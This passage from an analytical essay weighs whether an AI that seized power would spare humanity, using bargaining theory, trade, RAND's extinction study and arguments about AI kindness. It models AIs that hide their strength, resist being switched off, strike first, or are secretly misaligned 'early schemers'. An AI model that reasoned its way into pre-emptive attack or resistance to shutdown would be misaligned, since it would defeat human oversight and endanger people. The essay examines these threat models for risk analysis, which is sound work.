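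Greenblatt accepts this exception, and Christiano also lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people. Greenblatt adds that impatience usually makes takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from a takeover that takes years and has more reason to accept a deal now. That argument holds for an AI that discounts the future by half every year, but not for one that discounts it by 1% a year, because taking five years would reduce the value of the takeover by only about 5%. So an AI could easily be patient enough to take over the world but too impatient to wait a month to spare people it hardly cared about.

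Such an AI might still shelter the people it could save without slowing down. A few thousand survivors would be enough to prevent extinction, so impatience is a better reason to expect billions of deaths than to expect extinction.

### Priorities too small to act on

People and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities, even when doing so would take very few resources. Greenblatt attributes this to transaction costs, since arranging anything outside your usual work takes time and attention. He thinks an AI might have the same problem but considers it unlikely, because an AI running a huge industrial expansion would be better placed to handle small things along the way.

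Another reason to doubt that an AI would forget about people is that they would be living on the planet where its expansion began, and quite possibly resisting it. It would have to decide what to do with them anyway, so most of the work of noticing the problem and making a plan would already be done. An AI is much more likely to overlook a commitment that doesn't affect its plans, such as a promise to a distant charity.

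The objection that an AI's small priorities might compete with each other is harder to dismiss. One commenter suggested that an AI might care about many other things as much as it cared about people, and that the galaxies it lost by slowing down for each of them would add up. Another pointed out that the rescue would take far more resources if the AI also cared about whales and chimpanzees. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about people's preferences than about those of other animals. Neither commenter estimated how much more the rescue would take, but at Ord's rate it could delay the AI by five years before using up a billionth of its resources.

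Levin doubts that a rogue AI would make this sort of calculation. He says today's AIs usually defy people because they have slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and he expects some future cases to be similar. His example is an AI that runs a physics experiment, finds that the result overturns its picture of reality, and sets out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. An AI that behaved like this most of the time would have trouble taking over the world. But after taking over, it would need to behave like this only once to kill everyone, and estimates based on lost galaxies don't account for that possibility.

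### The cost of looking after people

People need food, shelter and energy for as long as they live, so sparing them would keep using resources. One commenter on Greenblatt's post estimated how much computation an AI would give up to spare each person. The commenter assumed that keeping a person in minimal comfort takes a hundred times their body weight in matter, or about eight tonnes. If the AI could turn that matter into the best possible computer, it could carry out about 10³⁹ operations per second. The commenter equated one second of this to three billion years of work by all of today's computers, and concluded that no AI would keep people in their physical bodies.

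But eight tonnes each for eight billion people is 64 trillion kilograms, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. The AI would give up an enormous amount of computation but keep practically all of its total. As with the peaches, the conclusion depends on whether the AI measures the loss as a share of its total or as an absolute amount.

The burden would be heaviest at the beginning, when the AI's industry was small. We can turn it into a delay by assuming that the industry grows in proportion to the energy it doesn't spend on people. Let *E* be the industry's energy use when the AI starts supporting people, let *D* be the constant amount it spends on them, and let *T* be the time its industry takes to double. When *D* is much smaller than *E*, supporting people forever delays the expansion by about:

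(*D* / *E*) × *T* / 0.69

Suppose the AI starts giving people 20 terawatts, all the power humanity uses today, when its own industry uses 5,120 terawatts and waste heat has warmed the Earth by only about three degrees. If its industry doubles every year, this delays its growth by about two days in total. If its industry doubles every ten years, the delay is about three weeks. The delay doesn't keep adding up, because the industry soon becomes so large that a fixed 20 terawatts hardly slows it.

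The AI would have to cap the human population, or *D* would grow with it. It would have the resources to keep eight billion people in comfort for as long as the stars lasted, but they could not decide for themselves how many children to have.

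## The case for coexistence through bargaining and trade

An AI that gave no weight to human lives might still prefer a settlement to a war, because a war would use up or destroy things it wanted. The political scientist James Fearon based a well-known theory of human conflict on this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that if war wastes resources, two rational enemies should always be able to divide those resources in a way that leaves both better off than fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AIs with roughly human abilities.

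### What each side could get by fighting

Suppose that people and a rival both want resources worth 1 in total, and that the winner of a war would take everything. The rival would win with probability *p*. Fighting would cost the rival *a* and people *b*, so the rival can expect *p* − *a* from a war and people can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. If the two sides instead agree that the rival gets a share *x*, both prefer the agreement to war whenever:

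*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

As long as war costs anything, some value of *x* satisfies this. Goldstein measures the cost as the share *d* of the resources that a war would destroy, no matter who won, so *a* = *pd* and *b* = (1 − *p*)*d*.

| Rival's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | What people can expect from war | What people could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 32% | 32% to 52% |
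| 99% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.1% |

The model does not determine where in the range the two sides would settle. A rival that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would give people hardly more than the minimum. Even at 60%, people would have to hand over about half of a world they now own almost entirely, but they would be alive and still have a say in the future.

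The bottom row is probably a better guide to a very strong rival than the middle row, because a far stronger side can win without destroying much. Goldstein therefore limits his argument to AIs of roughly human strength, and says bargaining models do not apply to people stepping on ant-hills.

### Why rational enemies still fight

Wars happen, so something must sometimes prevent these bargains. Fearon's explanations were that each side hides information from the other, that promises may not bind, and that the two sides may want something they can't divide.

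Hidden information matters because the two sides have to agree roughly on who would win. Suppose war would destroy a share *d* = 20% of the resources, and people put the rival's chance of winning at 60% while the rival puts it at 90%. The rival expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the resources from war and will accept no less. People expect 32%, so they will offer no more than 68%, and no deal is possible. In general, bargaining fails when the rival's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds people's estimate by more than *d* / (1 − *d*), which here is 25 percentage points.

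Human enemies can judge who would win a war by looking at past wars and counting each other's tanks. Goldstein thinks people and AIs would find it much harder to agree. They have never fought a war, nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and a biological weapon that could devastate one side might do nothing to the other. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. Both sides would also have reasons to lie about their strength. An AI would gain by exaggerating its strength if it wanted concessions, or by hiding it if it expected people to switch it off.

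Even with perfect information, a bargain can fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps everything in both, less the 20% that war destroys. The rival has a 10% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance later. By attacking now, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the rival will refuse anything less than 0.72 in the second period, the amount it could expect from war, which leaves them at most 0.28. Even if the rival let them have everything in the first period, they would get only 1.28 in total, so they do better by attacking.

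Both sides would be better off if the rival promised people half of everything in the second period and kept its promise. People would get 1.5 instead of the 1.44 they could expect from a war now, and the rival would get 0.5 instead of 0.16. But people have no reason to believe the promise, because the rival could expect 0.72 by breaking it.

If the rival expects people to attack while they are still stronger, it has a reason to strike first, even though it would much rather wait. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Wolfhart Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

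Human states have fought over smaller shifts in power. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects AIs to gain strength much faster than states do, because more data and computing power reliably improve them, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they increasingly help build their own successors. But a deal would be possible again if the rival's chance of winning rose only to 50% in the second period, because people could then get up to 1.6 by waiting.

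Fearon doubted that indivisible goods cause many wars by themselves, since one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Energy, territory and computing power are easy to divide, but an off switch either works or doesn't. It is also hard to compensate an AI for accepting one, because an AI that people can switch off has little power to make them keep their promises. Similarly, if people let an AI improve itself in return for something, they may have little power to make it keep its side of the deal.

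If bargaining fails, the war need not be total. Human enemies often keep to an obvious limit, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to keep to it too. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs could find no such limit, because AIs would have no civilians or cities to match ours and their data centres might be in the middle of our cities.

### Making promises that hold

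Goldstein's remedies address the causes of conflict he identifies. Better ways of measuring AI abilities would narrow the disagreement about who would win, and a cap on how fast those abilities grew would make the shift in power more gradual. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Finally, he adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing price lists for acts of war. For example, each human city might be matched with a cluster of AI computers that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city.

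An AI should be willing to accept less in a deal while it is weak than after it grows stronger. In the two-period example, the rival expects only 0.16 from a war at the start and would accept any deal that reliably gave it more. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed that developers use this by offering future payment to an AI that is secretly misaligned but too weak to be confident of taking over. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment or do honest work on making later AIs safe.

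For a deal to work, the AI would have to believe that people would keep their side of it, which is difficult when its developer controls everything it sees and often tests it with invented situations. The deal also would not bind the stronger AIs that came later, but it could help people prevent those AIs from being misaligned, which would be worth far more than another deal.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

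In the most developed proposal, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving AIs legal rights to protect humans, whether or not the AIs are conscious. They start from current law, under which a company owns its AIs and may delete or retrain them whenever it likes. The company has good reason to do so, since an AI that shares 40% of its goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. The company gets the benefit, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

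Salib (a law professor) and Goldstein model the result as a game. Attacking means trying to permanently disable the other side. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their ranking matters. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, an attack yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful.

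A legal right not to be switched off might keep the peace, but only while people exploited the AI. They could still make it work for them full time, though they would have to treat it less badly. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get a payoff of 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. If people did leave it alone, the AI would do better by attacking them.

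It is also fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would rather leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that required them to give something up every day.

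A contract not to fight would be no better, since the loser of a war could not take the winner to court. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to let AIs make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could make either side deliver what it owed. AIs would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate their earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged them. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A war can happen only once, but trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from a successful surprise attack.

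Neither side would then want to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by fighting, so each side would still need to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help build this trust, by showing publicly that people meant to trade.

The figure of 1,667 is calculated without discounting future trades. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth only a fraction *δ* of the one before, even an endless series is worth just 3 / (1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. So if each trade carried more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, no number of trades would be enough.

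A more serious problem is that the model gives conquest a fixed value while the value of trade keeps adding up. An AI that won a war could keep using the captured land, factories and power stations to produce things. Let *g* be the value of what they produce in the time one trade would have taken. After *t* trades, peace has given the AI 3*t*, while conquest would have given it 5,000 + *gt*. Trade takes 5,000 rounds to catch up if *g* is 2, and never does if *g* is 3 or more. The AI therefore has a lasting reason to keep the peace only if people are worth more to it as partners than their resources would be without them.

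Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but in neither case could one side have replaced the other with machines.

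They also describe how the Portuguese Inquisition singled out wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets, even though this stifled the country's trade. Trade had made the merchants useful to Portugal, but it had also given them wealth worth taking. Salib and Goldstein take this as a reason to protect AIs' property from people, but people would also need their property protected from AIs.

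### What people could sell

Human work might stay valuable for a while because people would still be better at some jobs, such as delicate work with their hands. Salib and Goldstein expect people to lose that advantage eventually. For the longer term, they rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. They illustrate this with an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers.

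Suppose the AI can use an hour on one of its computers either to find 1,000 primes or to direct robots through ten repairs. Each repair then means finding 100 fewer primes. A person can do only one repair an hour and is very bad at finding primes. The AI is ten times as good at repairs, but it still gains by hiring the person if it can provide something in return while giving up fewer than 100 primes per repair. This remains true however clever the AI becomes, because there are always more primes to find.

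Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the worker can live on the wage. Suppose that, for each hour of work, growing the worker's food and heating the worker's home takes as much energy as the AI would need for twenty repairs. If both have to buy energy in the same market, the worker earns at most the value of one repair an hour but has to spend the value of twenty. The worker would starve even though the AI was willing to hire them at the going rate.

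In his essay on why superintelligences would not spare Earth a little sunlight, Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain by trading what they already have, but not that the weaker side's work is worth more than the land and sunlight it lives on. Horses still had a comparative advantage at something after cars arrived, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

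Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They think people would do better if the AI were short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive. It could then hire people for work that would otherwise use up chips, and pay them in energy. Chips might stay scarce for some years, since advanced ones are hard to make. But factories make chips from common materials and energy, so a capable AI could keep making more until it ran short of something else, and people need most of the other things it might run short of.

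Comparative advantage also depends on secure ownership. In the example, the worker can refuse the job and keep what they already have. A strong enough rival could take the worker's land instead of offering a wage. It could also turn the worker into something more useful. Soares adds in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that this might be a drone that didn't ask for payment. If anything stops the rival, it is the difficulty of taking what people have, which comparative advantage does not increase.

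### Trading with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that this is because we can't explain a job to ants or agree on terms with them. She rejects the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want and that we could simply take it if they did. Ants could clean and mend things in places that people can't reach, and we would gladly give them something in return for staying out of our kitchens. People and AIs can talk to each other, so the main obstacle to trade with ants doesn't exist between them.

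Her argument shows that a large gap in intelligence doesn't rule out trade. But ants would be useful for mending things largely because we can't yet build good ant-sized robots. If we could, we would have little reason to hire ants, however well they could speak.

The kitchen is a better example for Grace's side. There the ants would be offering to stop causing trouble, and better robots would make that offer worth less only by making ants easier to get rid of. People might be able to make a rival a similar offer long after their work had lost its value.

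### Living on property

People could also live off what they own. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued in a 2009 blog post called *Prefer Law to Values* that living among far more capable machines would be like retiring to a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on a small share of an enormously rich economy if AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. In a 2024 post with the same title as Salib and Goldstein's paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Matthew Barnett wrote that the paper matched many of his own thoughts on governing AI.

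Hanson's argument avoids the problem of wages, because people who own property can live on rent even if no AI wants their work. Its weak point is the assumption that the same laws would cover both humans and AIs. AIs could respect each other's property and still take ours, as human societies have often done to outsiders. The argument is strongest if there are many AIs of unequal strength, since the weaker ones might worry that their property would be taken next. If one AI, or a set of identical copies, held all the power, it would need no property law to keep the peace with itself, so the argument is weakest in that case.

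Salib and Goldstein would limit AIs' rights partly to maintain the balance of power. They would give AIs no right to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves or to keep comprehensive secrets. These limits might preserve the conditions for peace, but people would have to enforce them against AIs with strong reasons to evade them.

### A rival that almost certainly wins

If the rival is overwhelmingly strong, *p* is close to 1 and *d* is close to 0. The smallest share people could accept, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the largest they could get, 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), both approach zero. But leaving a gap for Earth in a Dyson sphere would take only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the rival's energy. If people had even a one in 2.2 billion chance of winning a war, their expected share from fighting would be about that large, and a rational rival would do as well by letting them have it.

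Even people with no chance of winning could bargain with the trouble they might cause. Suppose that killing them would cost an indifferent rival a share *f* of its resources, through fighting, sabotage or delay. The rival then spares them when *f* and their usefulness *u* together exceed *s*, the share it loses by leaving them alive:

*u* + *f* > *s*

Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system as one way to raise *f*. It would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over, but it would work only if the rival believed in it and couldn't disable it first.

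A rival might also not need to fight. If its factories were heating the planet, it could kill people by leaving the factories running, so *f* would include only the damage people could do while dying. Sheltering everyone might delay the rival by three weeks, which is within Greenblatt's estimate. To bargain for shelter, people with nothing else to offer would then have to be able to delay it for longer than that. Once in the shelters, they could no longer delay it, and the rival would have no reason to keep the bargain if it later found a use for the space.

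## The case that killing everyone would be too hard

The arguments so far assume that a rival with a reason to kill everyone could do it. The fourth view is that it probably couldn't, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Even if nearly everyone died, the survivors might be enough to continue the species.

The most detailed version of this view is in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. All three were researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer described the project for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the main findings.

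### RAND's hypothesis

The three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

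Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. He writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. In *Nuclear War Is Unlikely To Cause Human Extinction* (2023), Ladish likewise concludes that some people would probably survive even the most severe nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and crops fail. Climate scientists disagree about how bad that winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review from the University of Cambridge, cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, which would leave up to three billion alive, and another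 team's prediction of much less soot.

RAND's researchers were less sure about pathogens. They could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk or rule it out. Vermeer thinks such a pandemic could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that the main difficulty would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. Natural diseases are a much weaker threat. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how one could be the main cause of human extinction, and infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

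Geoengineering was the threat the sceptics found hardest to rule out. Vermeer thought people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A smaller amount of these gases than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although Vermeer and his colleagues were unsure what an AI would contribute.

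So the hypothesis did worse than the study's sceptical reputation suggests. Of the three methods, the researchers dismissed one, could not dismiss another, and thought the third could work. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because even a scenario with a 20% chance of killing everyone would not be conclusive. Because the hypothesis covers every possible scenario, testing three familiar methods could refute it but could never establish it.

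The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, made a similar objection in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It pointed out that the researchers gave no reason why a much more capable intelligence would use only methods they had thought of. One commenter answered that the Observatory should have named another method. That is a reasonable request, but the lack of an answer is weak evidence of safety. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the greatest direct risk of extinction may plausibly come from technologies nobody has developed yet.

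### How few people would be enough

Vermeer's best argument is that a disease killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99999% of people to leave fewer than a thousand.

Luisa Rodriguez examined almost exactly this case in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* She imagined a catastrophe that left 800,000 survivors, wrecked much of the world's infrastructure and disrupted the climate for some years. She thought humanity was fairly unlikely to die out within about a generation afterward. The survivors could live on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm and fish, and they would live in many separate groups, so a drought or an epidemic in one place would not kill the rest.

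Her toy calculation shows how much the separation matters. Suppose that each group has a 99% chance of dying out, and that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Then the probability of extinction is 0.99 raised to the number of groups. She worked this out for eight million survivors, and the same formula gives the figures for Vermeer's 800,000:

| People in each group | Extinction with 8 million survivors | Extinction with 800,000 survivors |
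|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | practically 0% | about 0.03% |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 92% |

A village of 1,000 is much more likely to die out than a region of 100,000. The table makes small groups look safest only because it gives every group the same chance of dying out. Rodriguez puts the minimum population with enough genetic diversity to recover at 100 to 1,000 people, but thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Vermeer's few thousand people might therefore have enough genetic diversity to recover, yet probably still die out, because a few bad harvests could kill them all.

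All of this concerns survivors of a disaster that has passed. Rodriguez expects the climate to recover within about ten years. Unlike a drought or a storm, a rival intelligence could search for the people it had missed. If it wanted everyone dead, the groups' chances of survival would no longer be independent, because the same machines would be searching for all of them.

### People who have already lost

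The Observatory's main objection is that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. It cites the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The figure excludes deaths in the previous four days of fighting, but even several times as many would be a tiny share of the population. The Observatory adds that an AI might win control with propaganda or by hiring people with stolen money. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan", if it wanted to.

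A commenter complained that this moved the goalposts, and it does change the question. RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could exterminate people who could still resist, while the Observatory asks whether it could exterminate people it already ruled. The Observatory's question is the one that matters for estimating the probability of extinction given takeover, because a takeover by definition leaves people with effectively no power. RAND's findings apply mainly to other routes to extinction, such as an AI trying to kill everyone without first taking control.

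Vermeer and his colleagues list four things an AI would need to kill everyone, and think the attempt would fail if it lacked any of them. A takeover would meet two of these requirements.

| What RAND says an AI would need | After a takeover |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Still needed, unless people die as a side effect |
| Control of the physical systems that would do the killing | The AI already has it |
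| The ability to persuade people to help, and to avoid detection | Hardly matters, because people can no longer stop it |
| The ability to keep going without people | Still needed |

The more time the rival has, the more likely it also is to find every survivor. Suppose that 800 groups of survivors are in hiding, and that each search has an even chance of finding any given group. After ten searches, there is about a 54% chance that at least one group is left. After twenty, the chance is less than 0.1%. If the rival searched once a year and had only a 5% chance of finding each group, it would take about 265 years to bring the chance below 0.1%, which is just within the 300 years that Greenblatt's definition of extinction allows.

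This is too simple, because the groups that escaped the early searches would be the best hidden. The survivors might also start new groups, though to offset losses of 5% a year they would have to do so at a rate that would otherwise double the number of groups about every 14 years. But the rival could also improve its searches, and it would control all the factories.

The later history of the Netherlands supports both sides to some extent. Over the next five years, the occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, roughly 100,000 people, which they could not have done without first controlling the country. About a quarter survived, many because neighbours hid them. Those neighbours had their own food and houses, and the occupation ended when foreign armies defeated Germany. People under a rival that controlled the whole Earth could not expect outside armies to free them.

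If a rival AI has already taken over, the Observatory's reply therefore removes two of RAND's four obstacles, but it does not show that the AI would use its power to kill everyone. Someone who thinks the AI would use a billionth of its resources to spare people can accept the whole reply and still expect them to live.

### Extinction that nobody intends

Vermeer also writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That is true of the scenarios they chose, which all involve an AI trying to kill people, but a rival's industrial expansion could make the Earth unlivable through waste heat without the rival intending it. The rival would not need to hide its factories from people who could not shut them down.

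Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe scenarios of "omnicide", which they define as an event that kills all or almost all human beings. They sort these events into five groups, according to whether a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or nobody intended to kill. Every case falls into at least one group. They present the scenarios as possible but still preventable, and don't say how likely any of them is.

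In the unintentional scenario, robots take over almost all paid work. Some countries grant them legal rights, and people become a minority of both consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines then becomes more profitable than growing food on it, and pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse. The people who protest have no economic or political power. Within a few years of the end of commercial farming, most of the people still alive die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

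The scenario is a useful answer to the claim that an AI would have to plan an extermination. It is a weaker answer to RAND, because only "most" of the remaining people die in it, and a few thousand might go on farming on land the machines didn't want. For everyone to die, the machine economy would have to keep expanding until no such land was left or it had changed the climate everywhere. The robots in the story also gain much of their power through wages, legal rights and elections. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AIs acquire by agreement with people, so deaths like these might raise the overall probability of extinction without changing the probability of extinction given takeover.

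ÓhÉigeartaigh's review treats AI differently from the other dangers for a similar reason. He calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several catastrophes at once. But he describes losing control of a highly capable AI as the scenario most directly linked to extinction, because the AI might transform the Earth's environment without regard for whether people survived. The smoke from a nuclear war would eventually clear, whereas an AI's industrial expansion would make conditions worse for survivors every decade.

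His review also considers disasters in combination, in which one catastrophe leaves people less able to withstand the next. RAND's researchers accept this, writing that after a collapse the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to recover, because they would be so much more vulnerable to whatever happened next. If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people, the survival of the other 0.01% would therefore be reassuring only if nothing further threatened them.

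### What a rival would still need people for

The last of RAND's four requirements, the ability to keep going without people, is the hardest to get round, and taking control would not give an AI that ability. AIs run on computer chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People mine the metals, run the power stations, repair the cables and operate the chip factories. The RAND report argues that if an AI killed most people today, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down.

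Even an AI that did not care about its own survival would need electricity to kill everyone, because killing the last scattered communities would take a long campaign after society had collapsed. A rival that attacked before it could maintain its own power supply would probably kill a great many people and then shut down while others were still alive.

A rival that understood this would have a reason for restraint, because it would need human labour. In the inequality that determines whether an AI spares people, their usefulness *u* would be well above zero as long as it needed workers. But it would not need everyone. If it could manage with 1% of humanity, including the farmers and doctors who kept the other workers alive, it would have a reason to protect 80 million people and no such reason to protect the rest. Those 80 million are a hundred times as many as Vermeer's 800,000 survivors.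 Dependence on labour therefore protects much better against extinction than against the death of billions.

This protection lasts until machines can build, run and repair everything they need. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes this as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". It would be reached when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, wrote in January 2026 that it was plausibly five to ten years away. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee argue about the abilities of today's humanoid robots and about tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have but have never written down. An AI could read every manual for a chip factory and still not know how a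 technician recognises that a pump is about to fail.

Neither of them thinks AIs can already do without people. In September 2025, another RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), said that many problems remained in making general-purpose AI models practical for controlling robots, though a generally capable robot might plausibly arrive in the near future. Hands were still one of the difficulties in mid-2026. Engineers had not yet built machines that could replace human fingers, and were still recording how people use theirs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter a sensing glove from Meta's researchers that records how people handle objects, which cameras often miss because the hand or the object blocks the view.

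Clark also noticed that an autonomous AI might learn the skills it lacked by paying people to wear the glove. Cotra makes a broader version of this point in an interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*. She expects that in the early 2030s AIs will surpass the best human experts at any task that can be done remotely by computer, and says they could then use human physical labour to build robots. For a period, AIs would be better than people at planning and science but still need their physical labour. If both of her forecasts are right, that period might last a few years or hardly exist.

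People could refuse to do the work, but they would have to refuse together, and they have ordinary reasons to build the robots anyway. Companies short of workers want them, and governments don't want to fall behind other countries. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues worry that an AI could take control of robots people had already bought, perhaps through a single software update sent to millions of machines. They suggest designing robots for narrow jobs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They propose this to limit hijacking, but it would also keep AIs dependent on people for longer. They admit that few, if any, such restrictions would avoid economic costs.

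At Ord's rate, a patient rival that waited ten years would lose less than two billionths of the galaxies it could reach, while attacking before its machines could maintain themselves might lose it everything. It would do better to wait and behave well in the meantime, since cooperative workers would build its robots sooner. A long peace with an AI that still needed people would therefore be poor evidence of how it would treat them later.

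A rival's need for human labour would also protect fewer people as machines learned to do more jobs. The last workers it needed might be a few thousand specialists in chip factories. Once machines could do those jobs and repair one another, the rival would need a reason other than labour to keep anyone alive.

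## Whether a rival with different values would care about people at all

A rival that no longer needed human workers might still spare people if it gave their lives even a billionth of its concern. In the comments on Soares's 2023 essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares and Christiano argued about whether an AI would care even that much. The essay warns against assuming that an AI would value the flourishing of other minds without anyone working to make it do so. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people, one way or the other, that it would kill them for their atoms.

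### A trillionth part of kindness

Christiano calls an agent "kind" if it gives some weight to what existing weaker agents want and will make a trivial effort for them, but no large sacrifice. He thinks people are kind in this narrow sense even to cows, since they kill cows when they gain something by it, but not for an arbitrarily small gain. He guesses that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on what weak creatures want.

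Christiano reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. He finds this confidence strange because the only intelligent species anyone has observed is at least a million times kinder than that.

He expects an AI's preferences to be a jumble, as people's are. The more separate parts the jumble has, the likelier it is that a trillionth of it is kind. Suppose that an AI has *N* independent preferences of equal weight, and that each has a probability *q* of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is:

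1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With a million preferences and a *q* of one in a million, the chance of at least one kind preference is 63%, and that preference would make up a millionth of everything the AI cared about. If *q* is one in a billion, the chance falls to 0.1%. The formula also assumes that the preferences are independent, which is doubtful because they would all come from the same training, and whatever kept kindness out of one might keep it out of the rest.

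Christiano adds that hardly anything would select against so small a trait, since an AI that spent a trillionth of its effort on people would score practically as well in training as one that spent none. For the same reason, training would hardly select for the trait either. Christiano accepts this, and says that whether an AI would have it depends on quirks of how minds form that nobody understands well.

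A sceptic might object that Christiano has picked out a human peculiarity, kindness, after the fact and expects to find it everywhere. Nobody would infer that an AI will love art because humans do. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to them, whether or not they were kind themselves. Humans are therefore a fair sample, though they are only one case.

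### How people became kind

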